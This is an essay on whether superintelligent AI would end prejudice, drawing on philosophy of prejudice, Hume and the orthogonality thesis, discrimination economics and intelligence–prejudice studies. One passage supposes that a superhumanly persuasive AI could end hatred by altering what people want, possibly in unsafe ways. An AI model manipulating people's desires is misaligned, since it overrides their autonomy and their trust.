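# Whether superintelligent AI would end human prejudice and social conflict

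## The question and the ideas it rests on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, though the leading AI laboratories are trying to. People who expect them to succeed disagree about its effects on society, including whether it would end prejudice, meaning a negative attitude to people because of their group, and the conflicts between groups that prejudice contributes to. Some expect a mind with far more knowledge and resources than ours to end both. Others answer that people's values do not simply follow from their knowledge, so hostility could survive even perfect knowledge, and an AI that learns from people or works for them could perpetuate it.

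The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh made the hopeful case in a 2026 opinion column for Arab News. He argues that humans evolved under scarcity, competition and tribal pressure, and that these drives have shaped how we use our intelligence. A machine need not inherit them. It might find that cruelty and domination are self-defeating, and the highest intelligence might favour cooperation and kindness. He adds that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest, an impression that surveys can test. He does not claim to know what will happen, since nobody has observed intelligence at that scale. He also says he is not using "intelligence" in its usual sense. The more kindness the definition includes, the less the claim tells us about a machine that is merely very good at solving problems. He also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks engineers may have to deliberately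 build something like maternal instincts into AI, which would be unnecessary if kindness came with intelligence.

*The hard problems for superintelligence*, an opinion essay on Substack, gives reasons for doubt. It defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and lists four kinds of problem where more intelligence may help only a little. The first requires countries to coordinate, as with climate change. The second requires people to change their habits, and information alone does not make them quit smoking. The third is religious and cultural conflict over values, which are "often starting points, not conclusions" and which arguments seldom change. The fourth requires somebody to give up privileges, and the essay's example is starvation, which it claims could be ended without new technology. All four are plausible, but the essay offers no data for them, so each needs checking.

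Rafizadeh writes about the machine's motives and the essay about people's behaviour, so they conflict much less than they appear to. Whether a superintelligent AI would itself be free of prejudice is a separate question from whether people would be free of it once such an AI existed. A machine with no ill will towards any group could exist alongside people who hate each other as much as before, and it could take their orders. People might also make peace, perhaps because AI had made them rich, while the machine kept repeating stereotypes from their old books. Rafizadeh's account of where human hostility comes from gives a reason to doubt that people would change. If the taste for domination is an evolutionary inheritance, people will still have it when the machine arrives.

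### What prejudice consists of

The word "prejudice" covers at least three things: false beliefs about a group, dislike of it, and an interest in keeping an advantage over it. A landlord who turns away applicants from a minority may wrongly think that they default on the rent, he may not want them around, or he and his neighbours may profit from keeping the district to themselves. Complete payment records would correct the false belief. They would not directly change the dislike, and full information might even strengthen the interest by showing him exactly how much he gains from excluding them. The three usually occur together, and someone who dislikes a group will readily adopt beliefs that justify the dislike, so it can be hard to tell how much of the hostility rests on error.

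Psychologists long treated error as central to prejudice. Gordon Allport's *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the founding work of the social psychology of prejudice, defines it as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization" (quoted in Sibley and Barlow, *An Introduction to the Psychology of Prejudice*, 2016). People may direct this antipathy at a whole group or at an individual as a member of one. If everyone had perfect knowledge, prejudice in this sense would end almost by definition, because nobody would hold a faulty generalisation. But a landlord might know that applicants from some group pay on time and still turn them away because he cannot stand them. Allport's definition does not cover him, because his hostility does not rest on an error. An optimist who relies on that definition has therefore not shown that such hostility would end.

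Allport also proposed a test for prejudice that complicates the optimistic view. Vinten (2025) reports in *On Prejudice* that Allport held that a mistaken prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if new knowledge fails to reverse it. In a longer extract in *The Origins of Prejudice*, Allport calls prejudice "actively resistant to all evidence" that would unseat it and observes that people grow emotional when somebody contradicts their prejudices. Vinten illustrates the test with a case that the philosopher Miranda Fricker borrowed from Nomy Arpaly. Solomon, a boy in an isolated farming community, believes that women are not half as competent as men at abstract thinking. Everyone around him agrees, and the local library's books on abstract subjects are all by men. At this point, his belief is an honest mistake. He then goes to university and studies alongside women who are plainly good at abstract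 thinking. If he still holds the belief, Fricker counts it as a prejudice.

By this test, giving people facts corrects those who were merely mistaken but not those who were prejudiced. An AI could therefore tell everyone the truth and many people would still not believe it.

The philosopher Endre Begby, whom Vinten sets out to answer, thinks Fricker is too hard on Solomon. Begby defines a prejudice by its content, as a negatively charged stereotype about a group, however the person came to hold it. Such stereotypes are usually generics, statements like "ducks lay eggs" that give no number. People accept that mosquitoes spread the West Nile virus even though most mosquitoes do not carry it. Solomon could likewise meet several brilliant women and reasonably keep his generalisation for a while, though Begby grants that enough such meetings would make it untenable. Vinten defends the older account,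 on which prejudice involves a fault in reasoning. The point about generics matters more here than the dispute over blame. It seems to imply that a person could know every crime statistic about a group and still say that its members "are criminals" because of a small minority, since no statistic settles when a sentence of that form is fair. Data may therefore not completely correct even the part of prejudice that looks like plain false belief.

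Later researchers found Allport's definition too narrow for other reasons. Sibley and Barlow call it incomplete because inequality can persist without antipathy. Patronising attitudes, which treat a group as weak and in need of protection, help maintain it, and disparities can also grow out of love for one's own group. *A Tribute to Allport* (Cottrell and Albarracín, 2007) reviews a volume in which specialists assessed the field after fifty years. One chapter concludes that the definition is useful but that researchers should widen it, and another describes how competition and conflict between groups create, sustain and magnify prejudice. The reviewers ask for more work on social structure, such as class and income.

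In 1958 the sociologist Herbert Blumer described prejudice as a sense of group position, emphasising the feeling that another group poses a threat. Bobo's *Prejudice as Group Position* develops this theory and finds important areas of agreement with Allport, so one need not choose between them. But they differ on a point that affects whether knowledge would bring peace. Knowledge might correct the faulty generalisations that Allport described, but the feeling that another group threatens one's position may be accurate, and a better-informed person would then feel it more reliably.

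Unequal treatment can continue even when hardly anyone believes in it, and in such cases changing people's minds would not end it. Vinten cites Renée Jorgensen's example of couples who reject the traditional division of labour between men and women but follow it anyway, because parental leave, working hours and pay make it the practical choice.

### Reason and ends

David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) gives the classic explanation of why a dislike would survive once the errors around it have gone. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reasoning discovers facts and causes, but that this alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. He learns from the arithmetic how much he owes, but it doesn't make him want to pay. If we cared about neither a cause nor its effect, learning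 that they were connected would not move us. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he means desires, aversions and emotions of every kind, including calm ones such as benevolence, which people easily mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance in the mind.

Reason can still correct many passions. Hume allows that we can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on something that does not exist, or when it leads us to choose means that will not achieve our end. If I long for a fruit because I think it delicious, the longing stops when you convince me that it is not. Hatred of a group for a crime it never committed is unreasonable in the first way. Persecuting a minority in order to become prosperous is unreasonable in the second, if the persecution makes everybody poorer. More knowledge should remove both. It would leave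 final preferences, which are desires for something for its own sake. Hume gives a hostile example, the resentment he often feels when another person injures him, which makes him desire the other's harm "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself".

Hume writes that our passions yield without any opposition the moment we see that a supposition is false. In Allport's account, prejudiced people get angry instead. The two accounts are compatible if people resist earlier, by refusing to look at the evidence or take it in, but then Hume's sentence describes an ideal reasoner better than it describes the landlord.

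Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes a similar separation for machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, go together with more or less any final goal. The name compares intelligence and goals to two axes at right angles, which can vary independently. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers, such as Derek Parfit, hold that certain basic preferences are irrational in themselves. An agent with such a preference could still be very good at getting what it wants. Hume's view would support the thesis, but Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume were wrong.

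The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay clever for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided the goals are not impossibly complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He concludes that an AI's intelligence is no reason to presume it is moral, and that one has to find out what its goals are.

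The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Under it, a superintelligence could be gentle, like the one in Rafizadeh's column, or cruel, and intelligence alone would not guarantee gentleness. Philosophers dispute even this limited claim, partly because they disagree about whether there are moral truths that would motivate any mind able to understand them.

### Knowing everything, and changing people

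Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, that no machine obeying the laws of physics could know everything, even with unlimited memory and computing power. This matters here because hopes for a superintelligent peacemaker often assume a machine that does. The paper's main evidence is chaos, the exponential growth of small uncertainties in some systems. An error that starts at size e and grows at rate r reaches an intolerable size E after a time of ln(E/e)/r. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the first measurement therefore extends the useful forecast by the same amount. In weather forecasting, for example, historical averages for a place predict better than simulations after about ten days. Quantum physics prevents anyone from reducing the initial error to zero.

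It is less certain whether human behaviour is chaotic, as the weather is. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or quite regularly. They treat whether the brain as a whole is chaotic as an open question, but think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable. If so, people would be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, because it could not always predict their reactions.

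Readers who discussed *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong were not much reassured. One pointed out that people cope with the weather largely by preparing for whatever comes, without forecasting it. Another said that ordinary people already manipulate others very successfully. A third agreed that a superintelligence would not be omniscient but added that it could still far surpass humans. These objections seem right about how powerful an AI could be, but they don't refute the point that there are facts about the future that no AI will know, perhaps including what particular people will do.

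Omniscience is still useful as a test. If everyone, not just the AI, knew every relevant fact, any remaining hostility could not come from ignorance. No real AI could inform people that fully, so it could not end this hostility by supplying facts either. But hostility that omniscience would end might well survive a real AI, which would know less and which people might not believe.

Whether a superintelligence could change people depends on how powerful it is. *The hard problems for superintelligence* contrasts an omnipotent god with the Greek gods, whose powers were immense but limited. Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, was asked whether a superintelligence could have changed the outcome of the 2024 American presidential election, and answered that of course it could. The essay accepts this for an omnipotent AI but doubts it for an AI more like a Greek god, because cunning opponents,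 accidents or the inertia of a crowd might defeat it. It also concedes that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion might solve even the hard problems, in ways that could be deeply unsafe. But such an AI could end a hatred by altering what people want, without telling them anything true that they did not already know, so its success would not be evidence that the hatred had been a mistake.

A hiring decision, a war and a language model trained on human writing mix false belief, dislike and interest in very different proportions, so it is of little use to ask in general whether superintelligence would end prejudice. One can instead ask of each what more knowledge, intelligence or wealth would remove and what it would leave.

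## An employer who knows everything about the applicants

Hiring is the easiest of these cases to quantify, because economists have spent decades trying to separate employers' beliefs about a group from their feelings about it. If an AI could tell an employer exactly how well each applicant would do the job, any false beliefs he held about the applicants' groups would stop affecting his decisions, but he might still dislike some of the applicants.

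### Two theories of discrimination

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) models an employer who dislikes dealing with members of some group and will give up money to avoid it. In effect, he subtracts a sum from what such a worker is worth to him. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The sum does not depend on how good the worker is, so better information about her does not reduce it.

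Edmund Phelps needed no dislike for his model. In *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (1972), the employer wants only to hire productive people, but he cannot see skill directly. He sees a test score, which is partly luck, and he sees which group the applicant belongs to. Aigner and Cain (1977) set out the model in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*. The employer's best estimate of an applicant's skill is

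estimate = group mean + g × (test score − group mean)

where g is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill and not from error. If g is 1, the test is perfect and the employer can ignore the group. If g is 0, the score is worthless and he can do no better than treat everyone as average for their group. In between, he pulls each score part of the way back towards the group's mean, much as a teacher expects a pupil with one astonishing exam result to do a little less well next time. This is statistical discrimination.

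Suppose that the mean skill is 100 in one group and 90 in another, and that g is 0.5. An applicant from each group scores 110, which is also the true skill of both. The employer estimates the first applicant's skill at 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 105 and the second's at 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 100. He has no ill will and his averages are correct, yet he rates the second applicant 5 points below an equally skilled one. Now suppose he wrongly believes that the second group's mean is 80. His estimate for its applicant drops to 95. If he also dislikes the group enough to deduct 6 points, he will treat her as though her skill were 89.

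The total gap is now 16 points: 5 from the false belief, 5 from accurate guesswork about groups and 6 from taste. Telling the employer the true averages would remove the first 5. Perfect information about the two applicants would remove 10, because he would see that both are worth 110, but the 6 points from taste would remain. Accurate guesswork fits none of the three parts of prejudice described earlier, but losing the job because of it is just as bad for the applicant.

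Ignorance can do much more damage than this. Aigner and Cain consider two groups with the same skills and a test that is less reliable for one of them. They cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students. In their most extreme example, the test is perfect for white applicants and worthless for Black ones, and firms hire only people they expect to be better than average. Half the white applicants get jobs, but no Black applicants do, because firms can't tell which of them are above average and so expect each to be average. Perfect information would end this exclusion.

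Aigner and Cain concluded that the statistical theories probably do not account for most discrimination in the labour market. They argued that if bad tests caused a large gap, somebody would have a reason to sell better ones, and that the differences in pay between Black and white workers looked too big for employers' caution to explain. One therefore has to find out how much unequal treatment comes from belief and how much from dislike.

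### Telling belief from dislike

The economist John List studied discrimination in the market for sports cards, the pictures of athletes that fans collect and trade. *The Nature and Extent of Discrimination in the Marketplace* (List 2004) combines data from negotiations between traders with additional field experiments, with more than 1,100 participants in all. Members of minorities received worse opening and final offers, which List attributed to statistical discrimination rather than animus. A trader who already knew the worst price the other person would accept would gain nothing from considering that person's race, but could also hold each customer to that price.

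Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) explain in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* why inferences of this kind are harder than they look. The 16-point gap could come from an employer who thinks the two groups equally skilled but has a dislike worth 16 points, or from one who has no dislike but believes that the second group's mean is 68. A researcher who sees only their offers cannot tell these employers apart. A researcher who also knows the true means will usually assume that the employer knows them too. She will then attribute 5 points to accurate statistical inference and the other 11 to dislike, although the dislike in the original example was worth only 6. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether taste or statistical inference was at work, but only seven, including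 List's, tested whether people's beliefs were wrong.

They then ran an online hiring experiment in which they asked about beliefs directly. First, 589 people in the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people played employers. Each looked at 20 profiles, which gave the worker's nationality, sex and age along with trivia such as a favourite film, and named the highest wage they would pay. Employers earned a cent for every question that a hired worker had answered correctly, which makes wages and scores directly comparable. The profiles did not include the worker's score, so in Phelps's terms g was 0, and employers had little information except the worker's groups.

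They offered Indians 2.14 cents more than Americans, a difference of 7 percent, although the Americans had answered 0.65 more questions correctly. A researcher using the usual method would conclude that the employers disliked Americans. But the employers, most of whom were American, believed that Indians had answered 2.72 more questions correctly, which more than accounts for the higher offers. Employers offered women 1.05 cents less than men. They were right that women had answered fewer questions correctly, but they thought the difference was 1.89 when it was 3.32.

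Bohren and colleagues then told the employers the true averages and asked them to bid for ten more workers. The premium for Indians fell by half, to about 1.1 cents. The gap between men and women grew to about 1.7 cents, because employers learned that they had underestimated the difference in scores. This increase is only marginally significant in the simplest analysis, but clearer in one that allows for differences between employers. So accurate information about groups can make discrimination worse. The employers never received individual workers' scores, the only information that would have made sex irrelevant.

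Any dislike of the workers was unlikely to show in the experiment, since the employers never met them and knew that researchers were watching. Part of the premium for Indians also remained after the correction. Bohren and colleagues did not ask about beliefs again, so it is unknown whether these employers doubted the figures or had some other reason.

Field experiments with landlords are closer to ordinary life, and the person choosing has more at stake. For *Tell me more…*, Zschirnt, Lacroix and Ruedin sent paired applications to more than 5,700 property owners in Switzerland. Owners discriminated against applicants with Turkish and Kosovar names but not against those with names from neighbouring countries. Applications with more information got more invitations, but the increase was similar for every group, so the gap remained. Information about employment did narrow it. This makes sense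 if owners were using foreign names to guess whether applicants would pay the rent, since most other details would not tell them that.

Minneapolis did the opposite when it tried to protect renters by restricting landlords' use of background checks, eviction records, income minimums and credit histories. Gorzig and Rho (2025) sent landlords fictitious email enquiries before and after the change. They report in *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination* that discrimination against African American and Somali American men increased, and that overall discrimination also rose relative to St. Paul. Landlords seem to have judged some renters more by their names once the policy was in place. Phelps's formula predicts this, because withholding information lowers g. In the worked example, cutting g from 0.5 to 0.2 widens the gap due to accurate guesswork from 5 points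 to 8.

Both results suggest that landlords were partly guessing, and an AI that supplied reliable facts about each applicant would give them less reason to guess. It is less clear that everyone would use those facts. *Experiments on Labor Market Discrimination* (Kingsuwankul, Rott and Reuben, 2026) reviews the evidence on sex discrimination and describes a 2014 experiment in which managers preferred to hire men for a task that men and women did equally well. Information about the candidates' performance reduced this preference but did not eliminate it. Managers with stronger implicit stereotypes, which psychologists infer from how quickly people associate words, were less likely to change their minds. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (Rackstraw, 2025) reports a similar result for race. Employers' responses to information about the productivity of Black and white workers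 depended on their implicit biases. These employers resemble Allport's prejudiced person, who does not change his mind when shown evidence. Other employers do. In a 2022 field experiment described in the same review, American employers underrated female programmers who were just as skilled as the men, and additional information about the candidates closed the gap in their beliefs.

Experience is a poor substitute for such information. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) examines the hiring records of a large American retailer. Managers whose first Black hires worked out badly went on to hire substantially fewer Black workers, and the effect lasted. A manager who stops hiring from a group also stops learning about it, so a little bad luck can leave him with a false belief for years. An AI with access to every store's records would not depend on one manager's first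 few hires. This is probably the kind of error that more knowledge and better reasoning would correct most easily, if the manager trusts the AI.

### Whether competition removes the taste

No amount of information about the applicants would remove the employer's 6 points of dislike, but Becker's theory gives a reason to think that competition would remove its effect on hiring. The prejudiced employer values a worker at 104 even though he knows she is worth 110. A competitor who doesn't share the dislike can hire her for 105 and make 5 points. That competitor expands, others copy him, and their bidding raises her pay towards 110. In the long run, as Aigner and Cain summarise the argument, the less prejudiced employers drive the more prejudiced ones out of business. Perfect information should speed this up by showing competitors exactly who is underpaid, but it wouldn't make anyone less prejudiced.

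Reynolds, in *Economic Theory and Racial Wage Differentials*, found this reasoning strong. He reviewed discrimination by employers, fellow workers, trade unions and customers, and judged that none of the mechanisms in the economics literature was sufficient to produce a racial wage gap. Kenneth Arrow thought the conclusion counted against the theory. If competition worked so well, the discrimination that Becker set out to explain should have disappeared, and it had not. Arrow listed several things that might protect discrimination from competition. An unprejudiced competitor may be unable to borrow the money to expand. Wages may also be rigid, so that an applicant whom others avoid cannot attract an employer by asking for less, and an employer loses nothing by turning her away as long as someone equally good is waiting. Information about workers would remove neither obstacle. Aigner and Cain,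 who report the list, add that economists had offered most explanations of this sort very tentatively.

Laboratory evidence supports one part of Becker's argument, that people discriminate less when it costs them more. Kingsuwankul and colleagues describe experiments from 2021 in which managers favoured a pool of male candidates about as much when the researchers labelled it only by the candidates' birth months, not their sex. Beliefs about ability therefore explained the choice. Any preference unrelated to ability favoured women, and in a 2024 replication the effect of such preferences disappeared when managers had more to gain from hiring productive workers. A small preference in a laboratory may be a poor guide to hatred. But if cost does discourage discrimination, wealth could work against Becker's mechanism, because an owner whom AI had made so rich that he no longer noticed the lost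 5 points could go on acting on his dislike indefinitely.

Prejudiced customers are a harder problem, because they can make competition reward discrimination. Suppose diners at a restaurant dislike being served by members of the second group and spend less when they are. A waiter from that group is as good as the others but brings in 104 where they bring in 110. An unprejudiced owner who pays everyone 110 loses money on this waiter, and a competitor who pays the waiter less or refuses to hire him will do better. Perfect information would make the owner discriminate more precisely, since he would know exactly how much his customers' dislike costs him.

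Estate agents who select tenants for landlords are in a similar position. In *Who Gets the Keys?*, a survey experiment by Lefebvre, Tovar and Tuffery (2025), 721 apprentice estate agents rated 2,163 tenant applications, and the landlord's preferences strongly influenced their choices. Facts about the individual also mattered, as high social status considerably reduced discrimination against minority applicants. Kingsuwankul and colleagues report that recruiters who preselect candidates tend to believe that managers want someone of their own sex, whether or not the managers do. Better information would lead a recruiter to drop that belief where it was false, but would give him no reason to stop favouring candidates of the manager's sex if the manager did prefer them.

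### Skills that differ because of past discrimination

The two applicants in the example were equally skilled, but their groups differed in average skill. Aigner and Cain generally attribute a real difference of this kind to "premarket discrimination", meaning unequal schooling and other disadvantages people suffer before they look for work. An employer with perfect information would see the resulting difference accurately. The table extends the example to everyone in the two groups, assuming that the employer offers each person a wage equal to his estimate of their skill, minus an amount for any dislike he has.

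| The employer | Gap between two equally skilled applicants | Gap between the groups' average offers |
|---|---|---|
| believes the second mean is 80, and dislikes the group | 16 | 21 |
| knows both true means, and dislikes the group | 11 | 16 |
| knows every applicant's skill, and dislikes the group | 6 | 16 |
| knows every applicant's skill, and has no dislike | 0 | 10 |

Once the employer has the averages right, learning each applicant's skill doesn't change the gap between the groups. Without that knowledge, the employer underrates the best members of the second group but overrates the worst by just as much. Someone in that group with a true skill of 110 gets an estimate of 100 on average, and someone with a true skill of 70 gets 80. Perfect information therefore moves money from the less skilled to the more skilled within each group. That is fairer to individuals, but even if the employer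 also has no dislike of the second group, its members still earn 10 points less on average than members of the first. Aigner and Cain do not call this economic discrimination, since pay then matches productivity, though they note that such pay is not necessarily good social policy.

Some of these differences come from prejudice that people expect to face later. Kingsuwankul and colleagues cite research at an American university which found that expecting discrimination in the labour market made women about 9 percentage points less likely to plan a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Arrow's list of obstacles included self-fulfilling prophecies of this sort. If employers expect little of a group, its members gain little from training, so fewer of them train and the employers turn out to be right. In a laboratory version that the review describes, researchers gave participants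 arbitrary stereotypes about what men and women were good at. Workers chose their specialities to fit, employers hired accordingly, and the pattern continued even after everyone knew the sexes did not differ in innate ability.

Those employers had learned a fact about the groups but still could not observe each worker's ability. If they could, they would reward anyone who trained despite the stereotype, and the self-fulfilling prophecy should gradually weaken. An all-knowing employer would therefore bring a real benefit, though mainly to people still young enough to choose what to study.

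Prejudice can also lower performance on the job. Bohren and colleagues mention research on baseball in which minority pitchers correctly expected umpires to be biased against them, changed how they pitched, and got worse statistics as a result. A club that knew everything would know that these pitchers were better than their records, but also that it would get the worse results if it hired them while the umpires remained biased.

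An omniscient employer could identify applicants who had been badly taught but would learn quickly if trained. He would have a business reason to train those whose work would repay the cost, and the competition Becker describes might even force him to. Training a man of fifty who left a bad school at fourteen might cost more than the employer could ever earn back. AI might make the teaching cheap, or make society rich enough to pay for it regardless, but somebody would still have to want to provide it.

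## Whether more intelligent people are less prejudiced

Facts about applicants can correct an employer's beliefs but not his dislikes. Better reasoning might do more, because someone who reasons well may see that disliking people is not a good reason to treat them badly. Steven Pinker makes this argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), his history of the decline of violence. He calls it the "escalator of reason", an image he takes from the philosopher Peter Singer, because reasoning can carry us further than we meant to go. If I want you to stop hurting me, I have to give you a reason, and you have no reason to care just because the person being hurt is me. A reason you could accept, such as that injuries hurt, also counts against my hurting you. I may have started arguing to protect myself, but the argument commits me to considering your interests too, and by the same reasoning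 those of people outside my tribe.

Pinker cites rising test scores as a sign that people's reasoning has improved. The psychologist James Flynn showed that average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century. Pinker calculates that an average teenager today would have an IQ of 130 by the standards of 1910, higher than 98 percent of people at the time. The gains were largest on abstract questions, such as what two things have in common, and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Imagining oneself in somebody else's position also takes abstract thought, so Pinker suggests that better reasoning helped bring about the civil rights, women's rights and gay rights movements. If a gain of 30 points did that much for humans, one might expect a superintelligence to have no prejudice at all.

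Pinker accepts Hume's point that reasoning needs some desire to work on, and he does not claim that reason alone creates concern for others. He assumes that reasoners care about their own well-being and live among other reasoners who can affect it, both of which are true of human beings.

Still, the fact that test scores and tolerance both rose during the twentieth century is weak evidence that one caused the other, since many other things rose too. Comparing people within the same society is more informative. If Pinker is right, those who reason better should be less prejudiced. Rafizadeh's impression of intelligent people would suggest the same.

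### The correlation

More intelligent people are less prejudiced on average, by the usual measures. In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, Hodson and Busseri (2012) used two British studies that followed 15,874 people born in a single week of 1958 or a single week of 1970. The participants took intelligence tests at the age of 10 or 11, and in their early thirties they answered five questions about race, such as whether they would mind a family of a different race moving in next door. Children with higher scores tended to express less racism as adults, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.29 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The relationship weakened but did not disappear after Hodson and Busseri controlled for education and social class. Since the tests came some twenty years before the questions, the adults' racism cannot have lowered their scores.

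Hodson and Busseri also report that 62 percent of the boys and 65 percent of the girls with below-median intelligence in the 1970 study went on to express above-median racism. They calculated these percentages from the correlations instead of counting people. The standard conversion they used adds half the size of the correlation to 50 percent. For the boys, a correlation of 0.24 in size gives 50 + 12 = 62 percent.

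Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues (2015), in *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice*, combined 23 samples with 27,011 participants. The average correlation between cognitive ability and prejudice was −0.19, and 21 of the 23 samples showed a negative relationship. It was stronger for ethnocentrism, a general hostility to other ethnic groups (−0.28), than for prejudice against particular groups (−0.16). They found little evidence that selective publication had inflated the result. The review is not fully independent of Hodson and Busseri's work, because Hodson is a co-author and the two British cohorts used in that work supply nearly three-fifths of the review's participants. But the correlations it takes from those cohorts are weaker than its average, so the result does not depend on them.

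With a correlation of −0.19, many intelligent people can still be prejudiced. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone with an IQ of 115 is, on average, less prejudiced than about 57 percent of the population, compared with 50 percent for someone of average IQ. Differences in intelligence account for under 4 percent of the variation in prejudice.

How ability has this effect is also uncertain. In three of the four British groups (men and women in each cohort), socially conservative views, such as respect for authority and support for traditional sex roles, statistically accounted for more than 90 percent of the relationship between ability and racism. Hodson and Busseri suggest that people who struggle to make sense of the social world are drawn to ideologies that promise order, and that these ideologies encourage prejudice. However, the British studies measured conservatism and racism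 at the same age, so racism might equally have led people to conservative views. Hodson and Busseri also reanalysed data on 254 American students, among whom those better at abstract reasoning were less hostile to gay people. These students also knew more gay people personally, which explained about a tenth of the difference. Ability may therefore reduce prejudice partly by bringing people into contact with those they might otherwise fear.

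### Which groups people dislike

Most of these studies asked about ethnic minorities, gay people and other groups that conservatives tend to like less than liberals do. Mark Brandt and Jarrett Crawford suspected that this choice of groups had affected the results. Their paper *Answering Unresolved Questions about the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice* (2016) used a representative sample of 5,914 Americans who had rated a much wider range of groups. People who scored lower on cognitive ability expressed more prejudice against groups that the public sees as liberal or unconventional, and against groups people do not choose to join, such as ethnic minorities. People who scored higher were more prejudiced against Christian fundamentalists, big business, Christians in general, the Tea Party and the military, according to Pacific Standard's *Trump Supporters Are Prejudiced—and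 So Are You*. Overall, people at both ends of the ability scale showed about the same amount of bias, but against different groups.

Brandt told PsyPost that he and Crawford had earlier found the same thing with openness to experience, a personality trait that people often expect to protect against prejudice. People high and low in openness both disliked groups they saw as different from themselves. If intelligence works the same way, more of it would change whom people dislike without reducing how much they dislike them.

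These dislikes are arguably not equivalent. Someone who dislikes the Tea Party may disagree with positions its members chose, whereas nobody chooses their ethnicity. Big business can also protect itself better than most minorities can. A shift in hostility from ethnic minorities to business executives would therefore be progress for the minorities. But people can also misjudge individual Christians and soldiers, and a society whose members despised each other only for their beliefs could still have plenty of conflict, as in Europe's wars of religion.

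### What people say and what they support

Even the more favourable attitudes towards ethnic minorities may have little practical effect. *Are Smart People Less Racist?* (Wodtke, 2016) analysed white Americans' answers to the General Social Survey, a national opinion survey, between 1972 and 2010. Nearly 22,000 of them had taken a ten-word vocabulary test. The table shows the percentage of people in each third of the test scores who held each view.

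| View | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people are lazy | 45.7 | 38.8 | 28.8 |
| Opposes having Black neighbours | 35.0 | 28.9 | 23.5 |
| White people have no right to segregate neighbourhoods | 63.1 | 75.5 | 84.9 |
| Black people face discrimination in the labour market | 65.0 | 71.1 | 79.3 |
| Supports open housing laws | 48.2 | 53.5 | 55.4 |
| Supports busing pupils to integrate schools | 27.0 | 20.1 | 22.4 |
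| Supports racial preferences in employment | 15.2 | 8.2 | 13.1 |

High scorers were much less likely to express prejudice and more likely to recognise discrimination, but hardly more willing to support policies against it. After Wodtke allowed for education, family background and other differences, people with two more correct answers on the test had 20 to 25 percent lower odds of expressing a prejudiced view. Their odds of supporting busing or racial preferences were also roughly 15 percent lower, and their support for open housing laws was not clearly different.

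Wodtke thinks this fits a theory that the sociologist Mary Jackman developed to explain the effects of education. In this theory, as in Blumer's, members of a dominant group defend its position, but the abler members understand the group's interests better and defend them more skilfully. They avoid insulting a subordinate group, since insults provoke resistance, and they endorse equality in principle while finding respectable objections to policies that would require them to give something up.

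A more charitable explanation, suggested by an article in The Royal Gazette, is that some respondents may have opposed busing and affirmative action but favoured race-neutral policies that disproportionately help Black communities. Others may object to racial preferences because they sincerely think employers should ignore race. That is a less convincing explanation for opposition to open housing laws, which forbid owners to discriminate when they sell, though some people object to any law that restricts whom owners can sell to. Self-interest may explain why the middle third of scorers was least favourable to racial preferences. Wodtke suggests that they may compete with Black workers for the same jobs more often than the highest scorers do, but calls this speculative.

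In Wodtke's data, white people born around 1910 who had higher scores were no less likely to call Black people lazy or to object to Black neighbours. Among those born in 1950 or later, high scorers were much less likely to do either. If ability reduced prejudice simply by correcting errors, it should have done so in the older generation too, since the stereotype was no truer then. But even in the 1910 generation, high scorers were more likely to say that white people had no right to segregate neighbourhoods and that children of both races should attend the same schools. The survey began in 1972, so the data include no interviews from before the civil rights movement and cannot show what the older people thought in their youth.

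*The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), by Theodor Adorno and colleagues, also gives mixed evidence. Onraet and colleagues cite it as an early statement that the most ethnocentric people are on average less intelligent than the least ethnocentric. Wodtke quotes it against the idea that people support prejudice and fascism "out of simple stupidity, ignorance or confusion". The book's correlations between intelligence and ethnocentrism were weak, and several of its most able samples were among the most ethnocentric.

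A third explanation is that able and educated people learn more quickly which attitudes they may admit to. *Smart enough to know better*, a University of Michigan press release about Wodtke's research, said that intelligent people are just as racist as others but better at hiding it. Wodtke did not measure concealment. He compared people's stated opinions with each other, and people who hid their prejudice from an interviewer might be expected to hide their opposition to school integration too. Hodson and Busseri reject the explanation, citing earlier research against it and arguing that nobody needs unusual intelligence to work out the approved answer to a blunt question about race.

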